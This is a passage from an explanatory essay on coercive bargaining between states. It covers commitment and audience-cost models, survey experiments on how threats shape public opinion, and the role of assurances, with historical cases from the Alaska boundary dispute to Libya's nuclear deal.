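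Dutta proves that if each side is stuck with probability *r*, there is always an equilibrium in which talks fail with probability *r*². When *r* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure. Commitments this weak tempt each side to make a slightly greedy demand, because it will rarely meet an opponent who is also stuck. When *r* is high, the two sides can settle on a safe split, but they may end up in the risky equilibrium instead, where talks fail 81% of the time at *r* = 0.9.

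A lot depends on whether each side can see how hard it would be for the other to back down. Dutta thinks they often can, because polls and rallies soon reveal what a leader would lose by retreating. He gives the example of the Indian activist Anna Hazare, who disagreed with the government over the contents of an anti-corruption bill. When the two sides announced their demands, nobody knew whom the public would support. Hazare then attracted huge crowds and could not have backed down without losing credibility with them. The government gave way because it had less sympathy to lose.

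Making the costs of retreating visible doesn't remove the risk of disagreement if each side is always either completely free to retreat or completely unable to. Dutta finds that the risk can disappear if the cost may take any value in between and each side observes the costs almost, but not quite, exactly. Suppose both sides face the same cost, and one demands a 0.90 share while the other demands 0.60. The greedier side backs down because it has been offered 0.40, while its opponent has been offered only 0.10, which is hardly worth retreating for. Each side would therefore rather demand less than the other, which pushes the demands down until they are compatible. If the two sides' costs are independent, disagreement also disappears as long as high costs are likely enough.

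Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached the opposite conclusion in 2008, also for costs that both sides can see. In their model, each side's commitment holds with a fixed probability, however much it has demanded, so both sides demand everything. They and Dutta therefore disagree about whether a larger demand makes the other side harder to move. For governments it probably does, since a leader can defend a small concession more easily than giving up nearly everything. But Dutta's more hopeful result also requires each government to read the other's politics accurately. Snyder and Borghard found that authoritarian governments often misunderstood the democracies threatening them, a situation closer to Crawford's assumption of private costs.

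Failure in one round also need not end the talks. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models negotiators who can make new demands after both refuse to back down, and who face a larger penalty for retreating the more they concede. In some equilibria, they agree immediately. In others, they open with extreme demands and soften them over several rounds, so a breakdown after two ultimatums may be only a wasteful delay. Dutta expects negotiators who know each other well to agree immediately. The model represents this familiarity by assuming that they won't stick to a plan when another would suit both of them better.

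Governments also bargain over many issues for many years. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), players meet repeatedly and can give up part of their payoff each time to commit to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If their commitments are incompatible, they lose whatever they could have shared in that period. When the players are patient and committing takes little of their payoff, both commit to half in almost every period in some equilibria. This shows that public commitments and fair deals can coexist, but not that real governments would find such an equilibrium.

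### When the alternative is war

*Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2009) models talks in which either side can go to war instead of continuing to negotiate. The negotiators know each other's costs and intentions, so a public commitment reveals nothing about resolve. It still gives a leader leverage, but when both leaders make one, war becomes possible.

In an invented example, two countries dispute a territory worth 1 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 0.10 by fighting, so war is worth 0.40 to each. Any split that gives each country between 0.40 and 0.60 is at least as good as war for both.

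Now suppose one leader announces that the country will take no less than 0.60, and would lose so much at home by accepting less that the leader would rather fight. The other country can still accept the remaining 0.40, so they avoid war and the first leader gains. But 0.40 is no more than the other country expects from war, so its leader loses nothing by making the same announcement. If both leaders do this, they need a total of 1.20 when only 1 is available, so they fight, although both would have preferred an equal split.

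Fearon's leaders can also become locked into a war, but they escalate because each is unsure how far the other will go. In this model, public demands can lead to war even when the two leaders understand each other perfectly. Tarar and Leventoğlu think this may help explain why leaders sometimes claim that a disputed territory can't be divided, since such a claim is a public demand for all of it.

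The result depends heavily on how voters treat a leader who goes to war. In the example, a leader who fights avoids the punishment for accepting too little. If voters punished an unsuccessful war just as harshly, the commitment would lose its force. Trager and Vavreck's survey results give some reason to think voters don't always do this.

### What evidence is there?

Laboratory experiments can test part of this directly. In *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (Heinicke, Mill and Orzen, 2024), pairs of people tried to divide 100 tokens by sending each other proposals in real time. If they didn't agree before time ran out, each received a fixed amount that both knew in advance. In some versions, one player could respond to a failed negotiation with a "nuclear option" that devastated the other player's payoff and greatly reduced their own.

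The players met anonymously and only once, so someone who cared only about tokens would never have triggered the option, but some players did. The possibility that it would be triggered put pressure on their opponents, who earned considerably less than in a version without the option. The players who held the option earned no more on average.

Heinicke and colleagues identify two reasons. First, some of the gains disappeared when players used the option. Second, the option produced more agreements, but mainly when the two players would have had more tokens in total if they had not agreed, so there was little extra for the stronger side to take. The option did help against opponents who bargained especially hard, because activating it made them more willing to compromise.

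In one version, the player had to activate the option before using it, and the opponent could see this happen. The harmful effects were even stronger in this version, which is the closest the experiment comes to announcing a threat. So a visible threat can win concessions and still leave the person who made it no better off. The concession condition doesn't capture this because it covers only whether the target yields.

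Only one player in each pair could make a threat, so the experiment can't show what happens when both sides threaten each other, and it doesn't test the prisoner's dilemma. The players also had no voters to answer to, so any commitment had to come from anger, spite or a reputation for being unpredictable. A reputation was of little use to a player who would never meet the opponent again.

Testing Leventoğlu and Tarar's predictions outside the laboratory is harder. A researcher would have to compare what governments publicly demanded with what they accepted, and know what each leader stood to lose by accepting less, which is rarely recorded. Governments also choose when to go public, and they may do so when they already expect to win or when the issue matters most to voters. Secret talks that failed may never come to light. Simply comparing the results of public and secret talks would therefore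 be misleading.

Survey experiments show that φ is often above zero, but they don't measure how large it is as a share of the deal being negotiated. Tomz finds that an empty threat lowers a president's approval by 16 points, but not how much of a trade deal the president would give up to avoid that loss. For tariffs, φ could even be close to zero in the United States, since Casler and Clark found that respondents generally supported a president who backed down. However, they asked about abandoning a tariff threat, not about accepting a smaller concession than the president had demanded.

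If φ is near zero for an American president in a tariff dispute, and equals 1 for a Chinese leader who has publicly promised not to give in, the formula gives Washington an expected 0.33 and Beijing 0.66. The assumption about the Chinese leader is no more certain than the one about the president, given how divided the British members of parliament in Tomz's study were about dictators.

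## How does a public threat affect politics inside the target country?

A leader who gives in to a public threat has to justify the concession at home. This political cost is *h* in the concession condition. Audience cost theory mostly leaves it out because it focuses on the sender's voters. In *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), Shuhei Kurizaki modeled both countries' domestic audiences together and found that a private threat can work as well as a public one, even though the target has less reason to believe it.

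### Kurizaki's model

The sender moves first and can leave things as they are, threaten privately or threaten publicly. The target then concedes or refuses. If it refuses, the sender either carries out the threat or drops it. Neither side knows exactly how much the other would lose in a fight. Whichever side gives way suffers politically at home, but only if the threat was public.

A private threat is less credible because a sender can bluff and back down without losing anything at home. But the target can also yield without a further loss at home, and the two effects can cancel out. Suppose, in an invented example, that half of all senders would gain 1 by carrying out the penalty and the other half would lose 4. Either kind would lose 5 at home by backing down from a public threat, so both would carry it out. The demand is worth 3 to the target, which would lose another 3 by yielding in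 public. The sender thinks the harm the penalty would do to the target is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 20. For simplicity, *q* and *f* are zero.

| | Private threat | Public threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the penalty follows refusal (*p*) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cost of conceding (*v* + *h*) | 3 | 6 |
| Target concedes if the penalty would cost it more than | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of a concession | 70% | 70% |
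| Chance that the sender carries out the penalty | 15% | 30% |

The public threat is twice as credible but wins no more often, and it leads to the penalty twice as often.

The target prefers secrecy here, however much the penalty would hurt. With secrecy, it loses 3 instead of 6 if it concedes, and it faces the penalty half the time instead of always if it refuses.

Whether the sender prefers a public or a private threat depends on *h*. Suppose the concession is worth 10 to the sender. A reluctant sender, which would lose 4 by carrying out its threat, expects 7 from a private threat and 5.8 from a public one, because going public sometimes forces it to impose a penalty it would rather avoid. A determined sender expects 7.3 either way. If *h* were above 3, both would choose secrecy. If *h* were 2, the public threat would succeed 75% of the time and the determined sender would go public. The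 reluctant sender would then have to go public too, because a private threat would reveal that it was bluffing.

All this requires the target to take private threats at least somewhat seriously. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) gives one reason why it should. Even a private threat risks a breach in relations that extends well beyond the issue at hand, so a sender that doesn't care much about the issue has reason not to make one. The example also assumes that the target can't publish the threat, but a real target can, and it may want to if it expects public anger to strengthen its bargaining position.

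Kurizaki uses the Alaska boundary dispute as a historical illustration. The United States and Britain, which then handled Canada's foreign relations, disagreed about where southern Alaska ended. President Theodore Roosevelt quietly sent extra troops there in 1902. The next year he let British ministers know through private letters that he would have American forces mark the line if a joint tribunal failed to settle it. The tribunal had three American members, two Canadians and one Englishman, Lord Alverstone, who sided with the Americans. The British government could present the result as a judge's decision, and it never had to answer a public ultimatum.

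Many Canadians were furious anyway, and the two Canadian members refused to sign. Secrecy had protected the British government, which made the decision, but much of the anger was in Canada, whose government had little say in that decision. We can't tell from this case what London would have done if Roosevelt had made the same threat in a speech.

### Why threats make people less willing to yield

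Psychologists use the concept of reactance to explain why people refuse demands they would lose little by meeting. The handbook chapter *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat* (2026) traces the concept to Jack Brehm's work in 1966. Brehm assumed that people believe they are free to do certain things, and he used "reactance" for the motivation they often feel to restore this freedom when someone threatens it.

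Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman applied the idea of reactance to international threats in *The Psychology of Coercion Failure* (2023). They argue that targets resist partly because a threat feels like an attack on their freedom to choose, and they support this with survey experiments. This matters for Kurizaki's argument because making a threat privately removes a leader's concern for reputation but not any resentment at being told what to do. If the leader feels that resentment, *h* doesn't fall all the way to zero.

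Matthew Gottfried and Robert Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, measured how a foreign leader's tone changes what voters want from their own leader. In the summer of 2012, they gave 2,500 American adults a story about a dispute with Russia over a resource-rich area of the Arctic. Some read that the Russian leader wanted to settle it through negotiations with international participation. Others read that he claimed the area by right and threatened to enforce Russia's rights on the battlefield if the negotiators didn't respect them. The story then ended in one of 13 ways. In 11 of them, the two countries agreed on a split that gave the United States anywhere from none of the area to all of it. In the other two, they fought, about 1,500 service members died on each side, and the winner took the whole area.

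When the United States accepted less than half, 38.2% approved of the president's handling if the Russian leader had made a moderate statement, and 31.5% if he had made an aggressive one. When the United States fought and won, approval was 28% after a moderate statement and 46% after an aggressive one. The aggressive statement therefore lowered approval for yielding by about 7 points and raised approval for a successful war by 18. For a president certain of victory, that is a shift of about 25 points in favor of fighting.

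When the opponent was moderate, fighting never won the president more approval than accepting a deal, however small the American share. When the opponent was aggressive and the president was offered 20% of the territory, going to war was more popular than accepting if the chance of winning was at least 40%. With an offer of 30%, war was more popular only if the chance of winning was above 81%.

These averages combine very different responses from the two parties. Republican approval of a successful war was 55 or 56% whatever the Russian leader said, while Democratic approval rose by more than 40 points when he was aggressive. A threat may therefore harden opinion most among people who would otherwise have supported a compromise.

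The aggressive statement threatened war and was about as blunt as such statements get. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the insult. A calmly worded tariff notice might provoke a much weaker reaction.

In *Coercion and Provocation* (2019), Allan Dafoe, Sophia Hatz and Baobao Zhang studied the effects of actual harm. They told an online sample of Americans about a confrontation between US and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. Among those who read about an attack on the US military, 64% were willing to use force to back up American claims, compared with 40% in the control group.

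People may also want a tougher response after an attack because they have learned something about the attacker, perhaps that it is more hostile than they had thought. To rule out this explanation, Dafoe and colleagues wrote a version in which the planes flew dangerously close together and collided by accident, killing the American pilot. Respondents' beliefs about China's intentions and military strength hardly changed, but they still wanted a tougher response. In a third version, the pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm on a routine patrol, and respondents became no tougher, so the death hardened opinion only when it happened in a confrontation with another country.

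This counts against the simplest view of coercion, that more pain always makes people more willing to give way. But respondents still cared about costs, and their most important concern overall was avoiding a conflict that could kill people. A pilot's death is also very different from a tariff announcement, so we can't infer much from the jump from 40% to 64% about how large an effect an ordinary economic threat would have.

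### Chinese opinion, and what Beijing does with it

The experiment that comes closest to testing an economic threat concerns China's currency. For years, American politicians accused Beijing of keeping the yuan cheap to help its exporters and threatened penalties if it didn't let the currency rise. In *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, Dimitar Gueorguiev, Daniel McDowell and David Steinberg (2020) concluded that this kind of pressure can reduce public support for changing the policy. That is a problem for the country making the threat, because some Chinese households and importers would gain from a stronger currency and might otherwise have supported its demand.

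Other research finds that Beijing can add to the public pressure on itself. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that incidents described as provocations increased public pressure on the Chinese government to respond, based on two survey experiments and a study of reactions to real US naval patrols in the South China Sea. Leaders who invoke a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they fail to act. On this evidence, a spokesman who calls a US export rule "economic coercion" may make a later compromise harder to defend to the public.

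Studies disagree on whether tough talk makes it harder for a leader to back down. In *Public Opinion and Escalation in the East and South China Sea*, Jessica Chen Weiss used two national survey experiments and found that Chinese internet users approved of symbolic displays of resolve even when no tough action followed. If this is right, a Chinese leader could denounce a threat, win approval at home and still make a deal.

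The wording of the threats may explain part of the disagreement. In *Authoritarian audiences, rhetoric, and propaganda in international crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) found that Chinese respondents disapproved of inaction after an explicit threat to use force but approved of vague bluster, even when no action followed. This matches what Trager and Vavreck found among Americans.

There is also evidence that foreign pressure can make Chinese citizens more cautious. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* (2024) reports that Western military actions lowered Chinese support for invading Taiwan, while economic measures had only a marginal effect. These actions were responses to Russia's war in Ukraine, so Chinese respondents could learn from them without feeling that anyone had given China an order. That may be why they didn't provoke the resistance found in other experiments,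 though nobody has directly compared the effects of pressure on China with those of pressure on another country.

Survey answers alone are weak evidence of what a government will do, because a respondent who wants Beijing to stand firm doesn't have to find new customers for a factory that loses its American ones. Chinese citizens are also hard to survey. Gueorguiev, in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, points to internet censorship and polling restrictions, which leave outsiders knowing much less about Chinese opinion than Chinese officials know about American opinion.

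Scholars also disagree about how much Chinese opinion matters. The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China's International Relations Discourse* sets out two views. In one, popular nationalism drives foreign policy and leaders choose popular positions to gain support. In the other, the Communist Party's propaganda department shapes opinion to suit the policy. Under the second view, the government partly chooses the size of *h*, which can still be above zero, because it controls the news and can play down a foreign threat or put it on every front page.

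When Trump threatened tariffs in 2018, the Chinese government asked the public how it should respond, and later defended its retaliation by saying that Chinese opinion supported it (Steinberg and Tan 2023, *Public responses to foreign protectionism*). The government may have been listening to the public. It may also have wanted to justify a decision it had already made and to show Washington that it couldn't easily back down.

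### When people turn against their own government

Julia Grauvogel, Amanda Licht and Christian von Soest found in *Sanctions and Signals* (2017) that threats of sanctions can also encourage protest in the target country. They argue that people who already oppose the government take the threat as a sign that outsiders share their complaint. Only a public threat can reach these people, an advantage of publicity that Kurizaki's model leaves out.

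But protest doesn't necessarily produce a concession. In the subsidy example, the target refused after the public threat because it would lose 6 by refusing and 7 by conceding. Suppose protests would add 2 to the leader's loss. If conceding would end the protests, the loss from refusing rises to 8, so the leader concedes and loses 7. If conceding would convince the protesters that the leader is weak and bring more of them out, the loss from conceding rises to 9, so the leader refuses and loses 6.

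Whether protests at home push a leader to give in to a public threat probably depends on what the foreign government wants. A leader can release a prisoner or reverse an unpopular law, satisfy both the protesters and the foreign government, and stay in office, but may expect to lose power if they want a free election. The threat also lets the government call the protesters agents of the country that made it. If the police can easily clear the streets, protest may add almost no pressure to concede.

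Grauvogel and colleagues' finding is about protest and doesn't show whether the threatened governments then conceded more. Senders may also be more likely to threaten governments that already look unstable, which would make threats seem to cause protests that would have happened anyway.

In trade and technology disputes, street protests in favor of a concession seem unlikely. Few Chinese citizens, for example, are likely to march for American limits on Chinese chip imports. Exporters and companies that need foreign parts do have a reason to press for a deal, but they usually do it in private. A public threat could make it harder for them to argue for a concession, because they would seem to be siding with the foreign government.

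### Ways to make yielding easier

Delivering a threat privately is the most direct way to lower *h*, and privacy also works for concessions that a government offers in return. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy was willing to take American Jupiter missiles out of Turkey if the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. But he didn't want anyone to see this as a concession to Soviet pressure, and the Americans warned Moscow that the deal would be off if it became public.

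Secrecy has drawbacks too. In the Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program's *Secrecy and Mediation in the Russo-Ukrainian War*, Mikhail Troitskiy distinguishes wholly secret talks from publicly known talks whose content is hidden. Both protect negotiators from pressure at home, but he thinks the second kind makes backtracking easy. His example is a Russian idea, reportedly put to a US envoy in 2025, of trading occupied land in southern Ukraine for parts of the Donbas that Russia didn't hold. Russia withdrew the idea after Kyiv and its European partners showed interest, and it faced few consequences because it had never made the offer publicly.

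Troitskiy recommends starting in private and then announcing a limited step that is hard to reverse, such as an agreed principle or a temporary ceasefire. Voters and legislators eventually have to hear about a deal, and they may reject it if it surprises them. So for a concession that needs ratification, secrecy mostly postpones *h*. The delay can still be useful if the government has gained something in return for the concession by then.

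Vague demands lower *h* too, which is why Schelling sometimes favoured them. They should also reduce reactance, because a target asked only for "progress on market access" can choose how to comply.

A vague penalty, however, lowers *p*, so a sender might do best with a precise penalty and a loose demand. But the target may not know what would satisfy a loose demand, and may then expect the penalty whatever it does, which raises *q*.

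Mediators let a leader accept a proposal from someone other than the opponent. According to Gottfried and Trager, the Kennedy administration was prepared to trade the Jupiter missiles publicly if the Secretary-General of the United Nations proposed it. The trade would have been the same, but Kennedy could have said he was responding to the UN.

*Can China Back Down?*, by Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston, reports a 2015 survey experiment in China about an invented conflict with Japan. It compared public approval of a government that threatened force and then simply backed down with approval of one that had some justification for backing down. Approval was higher when the government accepted UN mediation, turned to economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country, or cited the cost of conflict to its development. Approval was lower when the government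 backed down in the face of American military threats. Chinese leaders could apparently make the same retreat more or less acceptable to the public by giving a different reason for it.

People are also more likely to approve of an outcome that looks fair. In Gottfried and Trager's Arctic experiment, 80% approved when the two countries split the territory equally, 29 points more than when the United States got 40%. When the United States got all of it, 66% approved. However, in a symposium on the study, *War Public References and Survey Experiments*, the scholar Arena argued that some of the main findings still fit models in which people simply prefer more. Gottfried and Trager had also designed the dispute so that neither country had a better claim. A demand to repeal an existing law has no obvious midpoint, though the two sides can sometimes create one by adding a concession from the country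 making the threat.

The target can also present a concession as something it wanted to do anyway. In April 2010, the US Treasury postponed a report that might have named China a currency manipulator. In June, a week before a G20 summit in Toronto, China's central bank announced that it would make the exchange rate more flexible, and described this as a further step in its own reforms. The delay had given Beijing time to act before any public American verdict. Economic conditions in China may have led to the same decision, so the case can't prove that postponing the report worked. The central bank also didn't specify how far or how fast the yuan would rise. This made it easier for Beijing to deny that it had given in, but harder for Washington to tell whether it had won anything. Senator Charles Schumer, who wanted tariffs, dismissed the statement as vague.

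## Why do targets refuse threats they believe?

Schelling imagined one side ordering another to move back a mile and threatening to shoot if it didn't. The sender is also implicitly promising not to shoot if the target moves, and not to demand a second mile afterward. A target that expects to be shot anyway has a high *q*, the chance of being punished even if it complies. A target that expects the second demand has a high *f*, the harm from what yielding invites. Either expectation can make a target refuse a threat it fully believes. Schelling thought a sender could hardly prove in advance that it would keep such promises, except by a long record of keeping its word.

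Governments seem to think much more about their threats than about their assurances. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly counted both in the National Security Strategies that the White House has issued since 1987, and found thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

### The assurance dilemma

Pauly argues that the steps a sender takes to make punishment more believable tend to make restraint less believable. He calls this the assurance dilemma.

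Suppose a target would lose 10 from a penalty and 4 (*v* + *h* + *f*) from conceding. A president threatens sanctions that the president alone can impose or lift. The target puts the chance of the penalty at 0.6 if it refuses (*p*) and 0.1 if it concedes (*q*). Conceding therefore reduces its expected loss from the penalty by 5, which is more than 4, so it concedes. To look tougher, the president gets the legislature to write the sanctions into law, which raises *p* to 0.95. But now only the legislature can lift them, and many of its members want other things from the target. If *q* rises to 0.6, conceding reduces the expected loss by only 3.5, and the target refuses. In 2017, Congress similarly restricted the president's ability to lift sanctions on Russia over interference in the 2016 election.

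Some senders intend to punish whatever the target does. Japan kept its diplomats talking to the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. In 1975, after Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger wanted air strikes even once the crew was free, as a lesson to others.

Other senders mean their promises but can't keep them, which can happen when they have tied several demands to the same penalty. South Africa's leaders were under pressure over both apartheid and their nuclear programme. Pauly found from internal documents that the leaders expected no relief from sanctions if they gave way on the nuclear issue alone. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two demands until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions against apartheid.

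Allies can also undermine a promise. In 1757 the French general Montcalm agreed terms of surrender with the British garrison of Fort William Henry. His Native allies, who had come for plunder and felt cheated of it, attacked the retreating column.

A concession may also lead the sender to want more, as when a government admits to a secret weapons programme and so reveals how much it was hiding.

Making a threat publicly can raise *q* as well as *p*. Leaders often build support for a threat by adopting the demands of legislators, interest groups and other governments, and they may then need more people's consent to lift the penalty. The earlier subsidy example held *q* fixed, so it probably overstated how well the public threat would work.

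### Does power make promises less believable?

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested part of this argument. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising the US government in a crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus, and threatened "active measures" if Washington refused. Experts in the scenario took this to mean provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

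Two details varied at random: whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China, after a 2020 deal with Vietnam over other islands, had respected the deal or pressed Vietnam for more.

| Change to the story | Belief that China would act if the US refused | Belief that China would hold back if the US conceded | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
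| China kept its deal with Vietnam | No detectable change | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Beliefs are measured on five-point scales and willingness to resist on a four-point scale. If the belief columns roughly represent *p* and the opposite of *q*, a stronger China raised *p* by 0.40 points and *q* by 0.18. The rise in *q* worked against China, but power still helped it on balance. Keeping the deal with Vietnam lowered *q* by 0.34 points and didn't detectably weaken the threat.

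Power helped partly because *p* had room to rise, since the median respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat. If a target is already almost sure that refusal will bring the penalty, more power can do little except raise *q*. Cebul and colleagues suspect that American threats often fail for this reason.

The exact numbers deserve little weight. Respondents were citizens of a superpower and read a single story. The survey also measured assurance by asking whether China, once it had the islands, would still contest the American military presence "at a later date", which mixes *q* with *f*. The link between distrust and resistance is less certain than the effect of the Vietnam story, because a respondent who dislikes China may distrust its promises and want to resist it anyway.

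In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (2017), Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus give assurances a narrower role. In their model, a leader who publicly promises restraint faces an audience cost for breaking the promise, and so becomes willing to settle for a smaller share of what is in dispute. Such promises are necessary only when the two sides would otherwise fight, which can happen because neither side values a compromise much or because power is shifting between them.

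The Sudetenland crisis of 1938 shows the problem of shifting power. Czechoslovakia's border fortifications stood in the territory that Germany demanded, so giving it up would leave the country much less able to resist another demand. Hitler said he had no further territorial claims in Europe, but his army occupied Prague less than six months after the Munich Agreement gave Germany the territory.

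Pauly, by contrast, thinks a threat always needs some assurance. But he counts the promise implied in any conditional threat, while Kydd and McManus ask when a leader has to make a promise explicitly, so they disagree less than it seems. If the sender has no reason to punish a target that complies, the implied promise may be enough.

### Why yielding to a strong sender can cost more

States usually make compellent threats against much weaker opponents, yet the threats often fail. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that targets resist because giving in would earn them a reputation for giving in, which a strong sender is well placed to exploit.

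Suppose a strong state demands an island worth 3 to its owner, and refusing means a war that would leave the owner 8 worse off. If this were the only demand, the owner would do better to concede. But if yielding would bring demands for two more such islands, and fighting would discourage those demands, the owner would lose 9 by conceding. It therefore refuses, even though it expects to lose the war.

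The sender could avoid this by asking for less or by offering something in return. A side payment worth 2 would reduce the target's loss from conceding to 7. But the sender has to know that *f* is a problem, and Sechser argues that military strength makes senders more likely to underestimate it and offer too little.

In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser illustrates the argument with the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base at Hanko, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border further from Leningrad. At one point, Sechser recounts, Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and kept asking whether Finland would perhaps give up this island. The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. The Soviet Union attacked in November, lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers, and took more land than it had first demanded.

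Finland's fear of further demands was reasonable. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next year. But a government that doubted Stalin would attack might also have refused, so the case is consistent with the theory but isn't a test of it.

Sechser later tested this idea statistically in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018), which covers more than 200 threats. Threats succeeded more often when the sender was less able to make new demands in the future. According to Cebul and colleagues, targets were more likely to refuse when the sender was nearby, had attacked them before, or could project military power over long distances. They add that Sechser acknowledged the data couldn't prove that fear of future demands was the reason.

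In his more recent bargaining model, strong senders can also fail because they ask for more. Suppose a sender can make a modest demand, worth 3 to it, that the target will certainly accept, or a large one, worth 5, that the target will accept half the time. Refusal leads to war. If war is worth −3 to a weak sender, the large demand yields 1 on average, so the weak sender makes the modest one. If war is worth 2 to a strong sender, the large demand yields 3.5 on average, so the strong sender does better by making it, even though the target refuses half the time.

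A critic on the blog Duck of Minerva doubted Sechser's data because weaker senders do better in it than stronger ones. But Sechser's theory predicts something close to that pattern, so his supporters can read it as evidence for the theory.

Cebul and colleagues accept that targets worry about the future but doubt that they refuse in order to build a reputation. They think a target refuses because it expects the sender to keep pressing whether or not it concedes, and would rather hold on to what it has. That is closer to a high *q* than a high *f* in the concession condition. A side payment can offset *f*, but if *q* equals *p*, the left side of the condition is zero, so the threat gives the target no reason to concede and the payment has to cover the whole cost of conceding.

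### Rivals and allies

Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) emphasizes the relationship between the two governments. His central idea is conflict expectations, meaning how much each side expects to clash with the other. A target that expects many future disputes worries that its rival will use a concession against it later, either by drawing strength from it or by treating it as a sign of weakness. An ally worries much less about this.

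Suppose the left side of the concession condition is 7 and *h*, the political cost of being seen to yield, is 1. With the same threat, the sender can obtain a concession worth almost 5 from an ally whose *f* is 1, but less than 1 from a rival whose *f* is 5.

Expecting future conflict makes a target less willing to concede, but it makes the sender more willing to threaten. A government gains little by damaging an ally's economy, so it threatens allies only when the issue matters and the sanctions would hurt the ally far more than itself. Damaging a rival's economy is partly a benefit, so sanctions are worth imposing even if they win no concessions. The resulting paradox is that governments often threaten rivals but gain little, and gain more from their rare threats against allies.

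Drezner's argument also gives rivals a reason to doubt the sender's assurances. If the sender benefits from the target's losses, the target has reason to believe the sender will impose sanctions, but also to fear that it will keep them in place after the target complies.

Drezner's argument is hard to separate statistically from Sechser's, because a target also expects more conflict with a nearby state that has attacked before. Threats from a strong ally are a better test. The ally could easily come back with new demands, so Sechser's logic suggests that the target should resist. But the target expects less conflict with an ally, so Drezner's logic suggests that it should concede.

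Pauly's list of 21 attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes allows a rough check of his explanation against Drezner's. West Germany, Taiwan and South Korea, which all depended on Washington for protection, made concessions when it pressed them. Israel and Pakistan made none. This mostly favours Drezner, although Pauly counts any nuclear concession, however small or temporary. But Libya, a long-standing enemy of the United States, gave up its programme in 2003, while South Africa, which was on friendlier terms with Washington, built a bomb. Pauly's explanation fits those two cases better, because Libya received assurances and South Africa didn't.

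A broader study, *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, casts doubt on theories of reputation and assurances, as well as those of tying hands and sinking costs. It uses more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue every mobilization and verbal threat that US presidents have used to try to compel a target since 1970. Pauly's four detailed cases all concern nuclear weapons, where a target has unusually strong reasons to fear what follows a concession, so assurances may matter less in ordinary disputes.

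### Doubting the threat or doubting the promise

A target may refuse because it thinks the sender is bluffing, because it expects to be punished even if it complies, or because it cares more about the issue than about the penalty. The refusal alone doesn't show which reason applied.

The best evidence comes from records of what leaders said to each other before they decided. American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During the 1990s, he told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He didn't doubt the threat, since the sanctions were already in force, but he saw no way to end them.

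A target's statements to the other side are weaker evidence. Iraq's Tariq Aziz complained to weapons inspectors that Iraq might comply more and more and still be attacked. He may have believed it, but a government that wanted to avoid inspections would have said the same. A government may also refuse different threats for different reasons. Cebul and colleagues mention some evidence that Saddam expected other powers to restrain the United States, so his refusals before the 2003 invasion may have been partly because he doubted the threats.

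A target's requests can also help show whether it doubts the threat or the promise, because a government that thinks the threat is empty has little reason to ask for guarantees. Its response when the threat becomes more believable can help too. A target that doubted the threat should become readier to concede, while one that doubted the promise should ask for better assurances or resist harder. According to Pauly, Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, responded to the invasion of Iraq and the capture of Saddam by demanding assurances.

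But the threats may still have mattered in the Libyan case. Threats and assurances both became stronger in 2003, and Libya might not have made a deal without the invasion of Iraq. Most of the evidence also comes from American and British officials who took part and have reason to credit their own diplomacy.

Pauly tries to rule out that a demand was too large by comparing how the same target responded to similar demands at different times. If the target refused one year and accepted later, after the assurances had improved, the size of the demand can't be the whole explanation for the refusal. This comparison works only if little else changed in the meantime, and over several years leaders, oil prices and wars all change.

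Targets that expect the sender to break its promise don't concede, so the sender never gets the chance to break it. Finding few broken promises in the historical record is therefore poor evidence that targets trusted senders' promises.

### Making relief believable

An assurance doesn't have to be perfect, and it can be fairly weak if the threatened penalty is severe. If a target would lose 5 in all by conceding and 10 from the penalty, the chance of the penalty has to be more than 0.5 higher if it refuses than if it concedes. If it would lose 50 from the penalty, a gap of just over 0.1 is enough.

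Written terms can help by stating which action ends which penalty. Pauly recommends giving each demand its own penalty, so that a target can concede on one issue and get some relief while the others remain unsettled. Specific terms should also make broken promises, like broken threats, easier for outsiders to see. Cebul and colleagues cite research by Levy and others that found audience costs for leaders who publicly promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. A sender might therefore do best to threaten privately and promise publicly, although the promise may reveal that there was a threat.

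Lifting sanctions in stages as the target complies limits what either side can lose. Suppose the target would lose 4 units by meeting a demand. If it meets the whole demand first and the sender keeps the sanctions, it has lost all 4. If both sides move in four equal steps, the target risks only 1 at a time, and a sender that cheats early gives up the remaining concessions. The sender has less reason to keep its word at the last step, when it has nothing more to gain. Staging also doesn't suit a concession that can't be divided or reversed, such as revealing a secret. And relief that expires on a fixed date, like the suspensions Washington and Beijing exchanged in November 2025, leaves the target facing the same penalty again unless someone renews the relief.

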